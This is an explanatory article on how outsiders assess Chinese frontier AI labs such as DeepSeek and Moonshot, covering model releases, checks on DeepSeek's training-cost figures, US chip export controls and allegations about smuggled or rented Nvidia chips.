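# Outside scrutiny of Chinese frontier AI labs such as DeepSeek

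## The labs, their models and the kinds of evidence

Foreign researchers, journalists, rival companies and governments are trying to find out how Chinese frontier AI labs build their models and what the models do. A frontier lab is a company whose models are close to the most generally capable ones available at the time. DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese frontier lab. Scrutiny grew sharply after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched the best one OpenAI then sold to developers. Since then people have argued over what that model cost, which chips the labs use, whether they copied from American models, how their chatbots handle politics and where users' data goes.

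Chinese labs let anyone download many of their best models, so outsiders can study the models closely, but they know much less about how the labs made them. Many of the people who make claims on the subject also have a stake in the answer. American labs compete with the Chinese ones, US officials have chip restrictions to defend, and the Chinese labs have customers and investors to win.

### The companies

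DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 and is its chief executive. Its first money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had started in 2016 with two university classmates. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any US restrictions, and funded DeepSeek on its own because outside investors then had little interest in AI. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026 at over $7 billion, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as top backers (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). A larger round followed in October.

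Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models; Junyang Lin, who led the work on them, left in March 2026 and founded a startup. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models, and MiniMax makes a series that had reached M3 by June 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, publishes the Ling models.

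### How a lab makes and releases a model

A language model produces text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, are learned in training and determine what the model does. Engineers measure a model's size by how many it has. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word). Most of the rest are in "experts", blocks of weights that the model uses only for some tokens.

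A lab can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them, making the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and examine the weights, though the training data and code may stay secret. A lab may also launch a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid service on October 23, 2026, and Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the weights were still to come. They were on Hugging Face, the website where most labs post such files, by November 5, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Until the weights were posted, outsiders could send the model prompts but could not examine its internals.

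In pre-training, the long first stage of training, a model learns from large amounts of text. DeepSeek says in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that it used 33 trillion tokens for the larger version of V4. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model's behaviour and skills. For V4, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding. It trained each specialist on good examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. It is ordinary engineering when both models belong to the same lab, but the accusations against Chinese labs concern distillation from models that belong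 to someone else.

Several releases can share one round of pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 is V3 with more post-training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. An outsider who counts the two Kimi releases as two full training runs will therefore overestimate what Moonshot spent.

R1's extra training taught it to produce a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, DeepSeek took about 600,000 samples of reasoning from an intermediate version, added 200,000 samples of other kinds, and trained the V3 base model on the whole set. Epoch AI estimates that the set came to about 6.4 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3's pre-training. A fairly small number of traces can therefore turn an ordinary model into a competent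 reasoner, which may be why OpenAI kept its own models' traces secret.

### The main releases

| Weights released | Model | Total weights | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
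| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | about 3 trillion | |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 trillion | |

V3 drew attention mainly from specialists. R1 came out on January 20, 2025, and a week later DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, losing roughly $600 billion in market value (Fortune, 2025). Investors feared that the low training cost DeepSeek had published for V3 meant fewer chip sales.

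DeepSeek took more than a year to follow this up. It released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, and chips from the Chinese company Huawei fully support the model, according to Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the lab estimated that its model was about three to six months behind the best American models at reasoning. A company has little to gain from exaggerating how far it trails its competitors, so this estimate deserves more trust than most of what labs publish about themselves.

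Kimi K3 worried investors again in July, this time about how cheaply Chinese companies could develop AI, as ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026) recalled in *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills, reduced cyber risks*. When K3.1 Pro launched in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index. Willison noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher at the time, with 58, and that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top before.

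### What US export controls restrict

Export controls are US rules that forbid or license the sale of advanced chips to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) recounts the several rounds that the Commerce Department has issued since 2022. Nvidia responded by making weaker chips for the Chinese market. Its 2022 generation, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200, as well as the H800 and H20, which it designed to comply with the rules at the time. Washington loosened the rules somewhat in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, with conditions that include tests by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number that go to US customers. Blackwell, the generation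 after Hopper (B200, B300, GB200 and GB300), stays under a presumption of denial, as the law firm Fenwick notes, meaning officials will normally refuse a licence. The same presumption covers sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The presumption did much less to stop a Chinese lab from using the internet to rent chips that a foreign company owned in a third country. In November 2026 the department sought to restrict this with an interim final rule on overseas data centres, which CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes. The rule requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Proof that a Chinese lab used Blackwell chips therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone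 broke the law, which also depends on where the chips were, who owned them and when the lab used them.

### What an outsider can work from

The weights are the richest public source. Anyone can read the files, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model and test it without the lab's knowledge or consent. The labs' technical reports describe how they built a model and how it performed. These reports supply some of the information missing from the weights, such as the amount of training text, but readers have only the lab's word for it. Testers can also put questions to the public app and record which servers it contacts and what data it sends them.

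Business records are another source of evidence. Customs declarations, shipping papers and resellers' invoices may show that a chip crossed a border, but they often don't show who ends up using it. Chinese companies must also register changes of ownership. DeepSeek had disclosed no details of its October 2026 funding round when Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* listed the investors from newly updated registration records. Tencent again appeared, alongside the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, in a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek.

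The filing did not state the sum raised, so reporters had to get it from people with inside knowledge. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* draws on details of the round that the outlet had obtained. Yicai Global cites earlier reports of about 105.5 billion yuan, nearly the same amount. Both figures may come from a single leak, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

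Some evidence is available only to those who collected it. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American labs keep logs of the accounts that use their models. They can search those logs for customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk to train a competing model, but outsiders cannot run the same search. Governments have intelligence reports and can demand documents, but they often publish only their conclusions.

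### Four grades of claim

Claims about the labs fall into four grades, according to who can check them.

A *measured* claim rests on a measurement that anyone can repeat. Epoch AI confirmed most of DeepSeek-V3's stated size of 671 billion weights from its configuration file, a short public list of the model's dimensions. V3 has 58 layers that contain experts, with 256 selectable experts in each, and every expert consists of three 2,048 by 7,168 grids of weights. These experts therefore contain about 654 billion weights (58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168), and the other parts of the model account for the rest. Anyone can check the configuration file by downloading the model and counting its weights.

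A *calculated* claim applies arithmetic that anyone can repeat to figures the lab disclosed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, so Epoch AI multiplied 6 by V3's 37 billion active weights and its 14.8 trillion training tokens to get roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Outsiders can check the number of active weights but not the number of tokens, and if DeepSeek misstated the token count, the result would be wrong in the same proportion. Epoch AI could say only that 14.8 trillion is reasonable for a model of this size.

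In a *named assertion*, an identified party makes a claim but withholds the evidence. For example, Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on its internal test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3, but outsiders cannot run the test on either model. Accusations based on a rival's account logs or a government's intelligence also belong in this grade. The accuser at least has a reputation to lose, and critics know whom to ask for proof and what stake the accuser has in the matter.

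An *anonymous assertion* lacks even that. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter. The outlet attributes this to two unnamed people. Its reporters presumably know whether the two were present and what they stood to gain, but readers have to rely on the reporters' judgement.

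The grades rank claims by how easily they can be checked, so a claim from an anonymous source may rank low and still well be right. A claim can also move up a grade when new evidence is published. US officials and press reports had alleged, without publishing technical evidence, that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs (2026), in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, then reported traces of those chips in the labs' published weights. This finding raised the grade only of the claim that the labs used the chips, because weights don't show where the chips were or how the labs got access to them.

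## Checking DeepSeek's training-cost figure

The low training cost that unsettled investors in January 2025 comes from a table near the start of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek measured the training in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) on Nvidia's H800 chip and priced each GPU-hour at $2.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
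| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek assumed that an H800 costs $2 an hour to rent. It trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so it probably didn't pay that rent. Assuming a price of $4 instead would double the total without changing anything DeepSeek reported about the training itself.

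DeepSeek also said that the total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters. The report describes some of this earlier work. For example, V3 does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek first tested this method on two smaller models, training them on roughly 1 trillion tokens and comparing the results with 16-bit training.

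The post-training figure has a less obvious omission. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an internal R1-series model. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, so the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for V3's post-training can hardly include training that internal model.

### How the figure spread

Journalists soon used the figure for things it did not measure. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* opens by giving $6 million and 2,048 chips as the claimed requirements for R1, although both numbers are for V3. It later explains that the sum covers only chip time, not research or infrastructure, but wrongly describes that chip time as pre-training alone. In Bloomberg's *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*, Sun and Mackenzie (2025) wrote of the notion that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million to develop its "artificial intelligence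 system", which presents the cost of one training run as the company's development budget.

Their article reports the best-known criticism of the figure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the notion "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" and said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final training round, a fraction of the total. He was right about the final round, but DeepSeek had said so beside the figure, so his criticism applies more to the headlines than to the technical report. Hassabis also said that Google's Gemini models delivered more performance for their cost than DeepSeek's, adding, "We just don't talk about it very much." He gave no numbers, so outsiders can't test his claim as they can test DeepSeek's.

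### Could the chips have done the work in the time?

The test is to work out how much arithmetic the training needed, and then how fast each chip must have worked to finish it in the stated hours. The usual approximation is:

**operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 comes from two steps. To process a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use, which makes 2 operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more. For V3's pre-training the total is:

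6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Each hour has 3,600 seconds, so the chips worked for about 9.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds in all:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second

Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the plug-in card version of the H800, which can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. On that assumption, the chips ran at about 23% of their rated speed (their utilisation). If DeepSeek had a faster version, utilisation was lower.

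If DeepSeek had faked a low cost, the calculated utilisation would tend to be too high, and anything above 100% would be physically impossible. At exactly 100%, the same training would have taken about 608,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million. DeepSeek reported more than four times this theoretical minimum. The claim would still be physically possible if DeepSeek had used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, because the chips would have had about half the rated speed and utilisation would have been about 46%.

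Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs, and concluded that the puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. It attributed the expense to V3's design. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so a chip has to send most tokens to other chips for processing. Epoch AI estimated that for every token, in each of 58 layers, a chip sends 7,168 two-byte numbers to each of eight experts, which comes to about 10²⁰ bytes over 14.8 trillion tokens. Sending it all would take about 11 days if 2,048 chips each moved 50 gigabytes a second. The experts also have to return their results, and the backward step repeats the traffic, so communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run of about 55 days. To reduce the delay, DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate while sending data and sent each token to at most four servers. A utilisation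 of 23% even with these measures is believable for a model of this type.

Some people doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good for so little computing. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as many operations to train and did considerably worse on tests. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to V3's better design. Patel and colleagues, who criticise the $6 million headline figure, make a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-4o, which V3 beat but which came out seven months earlier. They cite estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a quarter each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall by more than half in seven months.

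### What the calculation would miss

The number of tokens and the number of hours both come from DeepSeek. The calculation would expose a false figure for either one alone, but not if both were changed by the same factor. If DeepSeek had used three times as many of each and divided both by three before publishing, utilisation would still come out at 23%.

The arithmetic also can't show which chips DeepSeek used. According to Patel and colleagues, the H800 calculates as fast as the more tightly restricted H100 but has slower connections to other chips. A run on H100s could therefore have taken the same number of GPU-hours, and how DeepSeek obtained its chips is a separate question.

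The calculation can also test estimates that seem too high. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. At $2 an hour, $50 million buys 25 million GPU-hours. If pre-training had taken that long, the chips would have run at only about 2% of their rated speed, which is hard to believe given how carefully the engineers had tuned the traffic between chips. Anyone who defends such an estimate has to argue that DeepSeek hid most of the training tokens or include costs beyond the final run.

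### The estimate of $1.6 billion in hardware

Eleven days after R1's release, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. They included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s in this total and mentioned orders for many more H20s, which Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. They valued the servers at about $1.6 billion and put operating costs at $944 million, but did not say how many years those costs covered. More cautiously, they said they were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

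Some press accounts put the cost of the servers at $1.3 billion, but the public text of the article now gives $1.6 billion and doesn't mention the lower figure. An earlier version of the article or a different chip count might explain the difference, but neither explanation is documented.

The estimate rests on SemiAnalysis's judgement of how many chips of each type DeepSeek could use. SemiAnalysis introduces the total with "we believe" and refers readers to its Accelerator Model for details. Its analysts follow the chip trade closely, but the public part of the article contains no invoices or shipping records, so outsiders can't repeat the count. DeepSeek also shared the chips with its parent fund, High-Flyer, which used them for trading, so even an accurate count would overstate what the lab had for AI.

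The two figures are compatible because one is the price of using some of the chips temporarily and the other is the price of owning all of them. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 make up about 4% of a fleet of 50,000. The whole fleet running at once would accumulate V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours in 56 hours. SemiAnalysis's numbers imply an average server cost of $32,000 per chip, so the V3 cluster would have cost very roughly $66 million. DeepSeek valued its use of that cluster, which lasted less than two months, at $5.6 million.

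The same numbers allow a rough check of the $2 rate. With the operating cost included, the average is about $51,000 per chip, which rent of $2 an hour would cover in just under three years of continuous use. The average mixes chips of different value, and the period the operating cost covers is unknown, but nothing here suggests that DeepSeek chose an absurdly low price.

Tom's Hardware treated the $1.6 billion figure as evidence against the idea that DeepSeek had caught up with its rivals on far less investment. That is a reasonable objection to stories that the lab built everything for $6 million, but it gives no reason to doubt the GPU-hours reported for the final training run.

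The cost of research before the final run is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues report that one of V3's main innovations, a way of using less memory when the model reads long texts, took a team several months and many GPU-hours. V3's cluster of 2,048 chips could supply about 18 million GPU-hours in a year, worth $36 million at $2 an hour. That is more than six times what V3's final training used. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what the cluster did for the rest of the time, so its experiments could easily have cost several times as much as the run it reported.

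### R1 and the $294,000

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without disclosing its training cost. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company was hiding how many chips it had. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, but warned that the true figure was equally likely to be higher or lower.

DeepSeek supplied its own number that September, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of the model by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The cost appears in the supplement, and the updated version of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has a full breakdown, again at $2 an hour:

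| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a forerunner trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The entries are consistent with the rest of DeepSeek's account, which reports using 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, or 101,376 and 40,960 GPU-hours. Peer review adds limited assurance here, because referees can question a method but don't normally inspect a company's machine logs. If the figures are accurate, they weaken the suspicion that DeepSeek has a hidden fleet of chips, since 512 is only a quarter of the cluster it had disclosed for V3.

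Epoch AI's estimate was thus more than three times too high, which gives some idea of how inaccurate such estimates can be when a lab withholds the inputs. Epoch AI had said in advance that its weakest assumption was the number of answers R1-Zero produced in each training step. It didn't know that number, so it used the one from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. In a smaller experiment described in the updated paper, DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each. If it trained R1-Zero in a similar way, that would help explain the lower cost.

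The $294,000 figure for R1 excludes the cost of training its base model, V3. It also excludes preparatory work on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek did on older A100 chips. The final training runs for V3 and R1 together come to about $5.87 million.

Press coverage again blurred the line between R1's cost and that of its base model, V3. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story, gives the cost of making the model as $300,000, while the text below adds about $6 million for the base model. A Reuters report carried by CTV News compared the $294,000, without V3's cost, with the "much more" than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost to train the company's foundation models. The report also gives R1's total training time as 80 hours, which accounts for only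 $82,000 of the $294,000.

### Comparable American runs

A fair comparison would need an American model of similar age and ability, with costs for the same stages, but the available figures are less specific. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, and Scientific American gives the same range for rival models. Altman made his statement in 2023, about earlier models, and it isn't clear whether he included research costs. OpenAI has not published detailed costs for any of its releases, according to CTV News.

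Llama 3 70B allows a closer comparison, because Epoch AI could estimate its training compute. It used about twice as much as V3, which would cost about $11 million at V3's cost per operation. By these comparisons, V3's final run was cheaper, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, but it doesn't look like a break with what other labs were doing. Hassabis likewise said that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". Patel and colleagues add that American training costs are misleading in the same way as DeepSeek's. If Anthropic had needed only tens of millions of dollars, it would have had no reason to raise billions from Google and Amazon.

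### What DeepSeek has disclosed for V4

DeepSeek was less open about cost when it released V4 in April 2026. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* has no counterpart to V3's table, and the long accounts of the training software and of pre-training give no number of chips, GPU-hours or dollars. They do give what the formula needs, and for V4-Pro the result is:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

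This is about three times the figure for V3. With V3's chips and utilisation, pre-training would have taken nearly 8 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

The true cost could be well above or below that. DeepSeek may have used different chips, and a newer type might have done the work for less. But V4's training was unstable, and DeepSeek's engineers sometimes had to return to an earlier saved state, which never happened with V3. The formula doesn't count the work they threw away. It also leaves out post-training, which probably took a larger share of the effort than V3's 5,000 hours did, because of all the specialist models.

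V4's low price doesn't help to check the training-cost figure, because a price depends on the seller's profit margin as well as its costs. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek charges $3.48 for a million tokens of V4-Pro's output, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic. Epoch AI attributed most of the similar price gap between R1 and OpenAI's o1 to OpenAI's larger margin.

### Four questions about cost

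DeepSeek is not listed on a stock exchange, so it doesn't have to publish accounts, and its total spending is unknown. It raised roughly $23 billion across two rounds in June and October 2026, according to figures from Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026) and The Information. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Shanghai newspaper's report that the October money was for model training, computing infrastructure and hiring. It also mentions earlier reports that DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. The fundraising shows what the company can now spend, but not what V3, R1 or V4 cost to develop.

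| Question | Best figure | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the final training run cost? | $5.576 million for V3, plus $294,000 for R1 | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each; Epoch AI found V3's hours plausible |
| What did all the research runs cost? | No published figure | DeepSeek excluded them from its total |
| What hardware did DeepSeek have in early 2025? | About 50,000 Hopper chips, in servers worth about $1.6 billion | Estimate by Patel and colleagues; High-Flyer shared the chips |
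| What has the company spent in all? | No published figure; about $2.5 billion to buy and operate the servers is the nearest estimate | The same estimate by Patel and colleagues, over an unstated period and without salaries |

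## Tracing chips through records, officials and reporters

Epoch AI's check on DeepSeek's GPU-hours gives similar results for several kinds of Nvidia chip, so it can't show whether DeepSeek had chips that US rules forbade it to buy. Investigators try to find out by tracing the hardware through shipping papers, licence files, court cases, and accounts from officials and industry sources who say they know where the chips went.

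### From Nvidia to the lab

A chip usually changes hands several times before a lab trains a model on it. A manufacturer builds it into a server, a cloud company or reseller buys the server, and a data centre houses it. The lab may own the server or rent time on it, perhaps from another country. Each kind of record covers only part of this chain. Customs declarations list a shipment's contents and stated destination, and company registers list a buyer's owners and address. Rental leaves the fewest public records, because no goods cross a border when engineers in Beijing log in to a server in Thailand.

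Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that bought chips from Nvidia, shows how hard chips are to trace. US authorities are investigating allegations that it routed large quantities of advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), an Associated Press report in Newsday. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about server purchases, and whether servers it shipped to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that "the chips that they bought from Nvidia did not even enter Singapore". A sales record with a Singapore buyer therefore shows who paid, but not necessarily where the servers are.

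Even governments with the power to search can fail to settle such a case. In 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned one of its executives, Alice Huang, but Singapore didn't find enough evidence to charge her. The US Justice Department has since charged an executive who worked with Megaspeed over the alleged diversion of chips to China (Holt, *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*, December 8, 2026).

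In 2025, federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on chips bound for China with those of an invented company. In 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. A proven case is stronger evidence than a press report because the defendant can challenge the evidence in court. But prosecutors go after sellers and shippers, and they can convict a smuggler without establishing which lab used the chips.

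Reporters can do some of this work. The New York Times found that two Chinese companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, had empty offices and connections to companies under US sanctions, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Anyone can repeat an office visit. An empty office is a good reason to suspect that a buyer is a front, though it doesn't show who controls the buyer.

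### Four routes to a chip

News reports often refer to a lab's "access" to banned chips without saying how it got them. The lab could have used any of four routes, which differ greatly in their legal status.

| Route | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase before a ban | High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, bought in 2021 | Lawful |
| Licensed sale | H200s approved for Alibaba and Tencent | Lawful if the buyer keeps to the licence |
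| Smuggling | Relabelled chips in the Texas case | Unlawful |
| Rental abroad | GB300s that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand | Contested before November 2026; above a size limit, supplying chips for it now requires a licence |

DeepSeek bought more of its early hardware before the chips were banned than the word "banned" suggests. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so DeepSeek broke no rule merely by training V3 on H800s a year later.

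Licensed sales resumed on a larger scale after Washington loosened its policy on the H200 in January 2026. Besides a volume cap and laboratory tests, the conditions require Chinese buyers to have export compliance procedures, including checks on their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The government also forbids military use and takes up to 25% of the revenue, as the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* explains.

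TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the loophole of renting chips abroad, which grew into a large business. Sier (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s affair will shut back-door trade of AI chips to China*, names Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that rented chips in South-East Asian data centres.

A chip can also pass through more than one of these routes. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A chip first sold in an ordinary American sale may therefore end up serving a lab in China.

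### The 50,000 H100s

The first widely repeated allegation came within days of R1's release in January 2025. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of export controls. He showed no evidence, and his company worked for DeepSeek's American competitors. Nvidia asserted in reply that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls.

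Wang's number matches the estimate by Patel and colleagues of about 50,000 Hopper chips, but they counted only about 10,000 H100s. The rest were mostly compliant H800s and H20s. Anyone who mistook "50,000 Hoppers" for 50,000 H100s would think the whole fleet was suspect, when most of it was lawful.

DeepSeek could hardly have stockpiled even 10,000 H100s before US restrictions covered the chip in August 2022, because Nvidia only began to sell it around then. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek more likely used smuggled chips or chips located abroad, but Patel and colleagues published nothing that would show which.

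### The dismantled Blackwells

In December 2025 The Information reported that smugglers had allegedly taken apart equipment containing thousands of Blackwell chips in third countries and shipped it to China, where DeepSeek used the chips to train V4. Nvidia told the outlet that it had seen no evidence of this and that "such smuggling seems farfetched", according to an AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie. AFP asked DeepSeek for comment.

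Readers have only an anonymous assertion to go on, but the alleged method would explain how smugglers could get past a check by Nvidia. An inspector who visited a data centre before the dismantling would find every chip in place. Nvidia is well placed to hear of missing servers, but it had a reason to play down smuggling, because proof would have strengthened the case for tighter limits on its sales.

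### The cluster in Inner Mongolia

A senior US government official made a similar claim to Reuters in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a cluster at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to Deccan Herald's version of the story, the official wouldn't explain how the government knew and didn't say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

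This claim is also anonymous, although the official's rank makes it more likely that it was based on some intelligence. It doesn't necessarily confirm the December report, because the official may have relied on the same informants as The Information or been influenced by its article. Later reports that DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia make the location believable but don't show what the data centre contains.

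The official added that DeepSeek would probably remove technical signs that could reveal its use of American chips. That prediction made the accusation harder to refute, because finding no traces would also be consistent with it. Nine months later, Unemployment Labs reported traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's weights, which supports the claim about the type of chip but not the one about Inner Mongolia.

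Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department immediately responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" without confirming or denying that DeepSeek had the chips.

The official said that US policy was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China" and that DeepSeek's possession of them could therefore be a violation. If the chips are in Inner Mongolia, somebody very probably broke the rules to get them there, though not necessarily DeepSeek. The case for a violation would be much weaker if the chips were in a rented data centre outside China.

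### Moonshot's GB300s

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had obtained servers fitted with GB300s and had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He also accused the company of distilling an American model. Stan (2026) reported the post the next day in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*.

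Kratsios's wording is more cautious than that headline. He said Moonshot had the servers and the access, but only that it "likely" used them for training, and he didn't mention Kimi K3 in that sentence. He also distinguished the servers Moonshot acquired from the chips it used in Thailand. Selling GB300 servers to Moonshot would have required a licence that officials normally refuse, even if the servers were outside China. In Thailand, Moonshot might only have paid a local company for computing time, and it is open to dispute whether the rules of July 2026 forbade that.

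Kratsios published no shipping records, invoices or data centre name, so both parts of his claim remain assertions by a named official. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which wants to sell in China, responded that the answer was to embrace Chinese AI, not to ban it. He was arguing about policy and did not dispute Kratsios's factual claims. Unemployment Labs' later findings also cover Moonshot's weights, with the same limits as its findings on DeepSeek.

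### How much of V4 ran on Huawei chips

American officials accused DeepSeek of using Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its V4 family of models. Hours after DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, Huawei said that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters.

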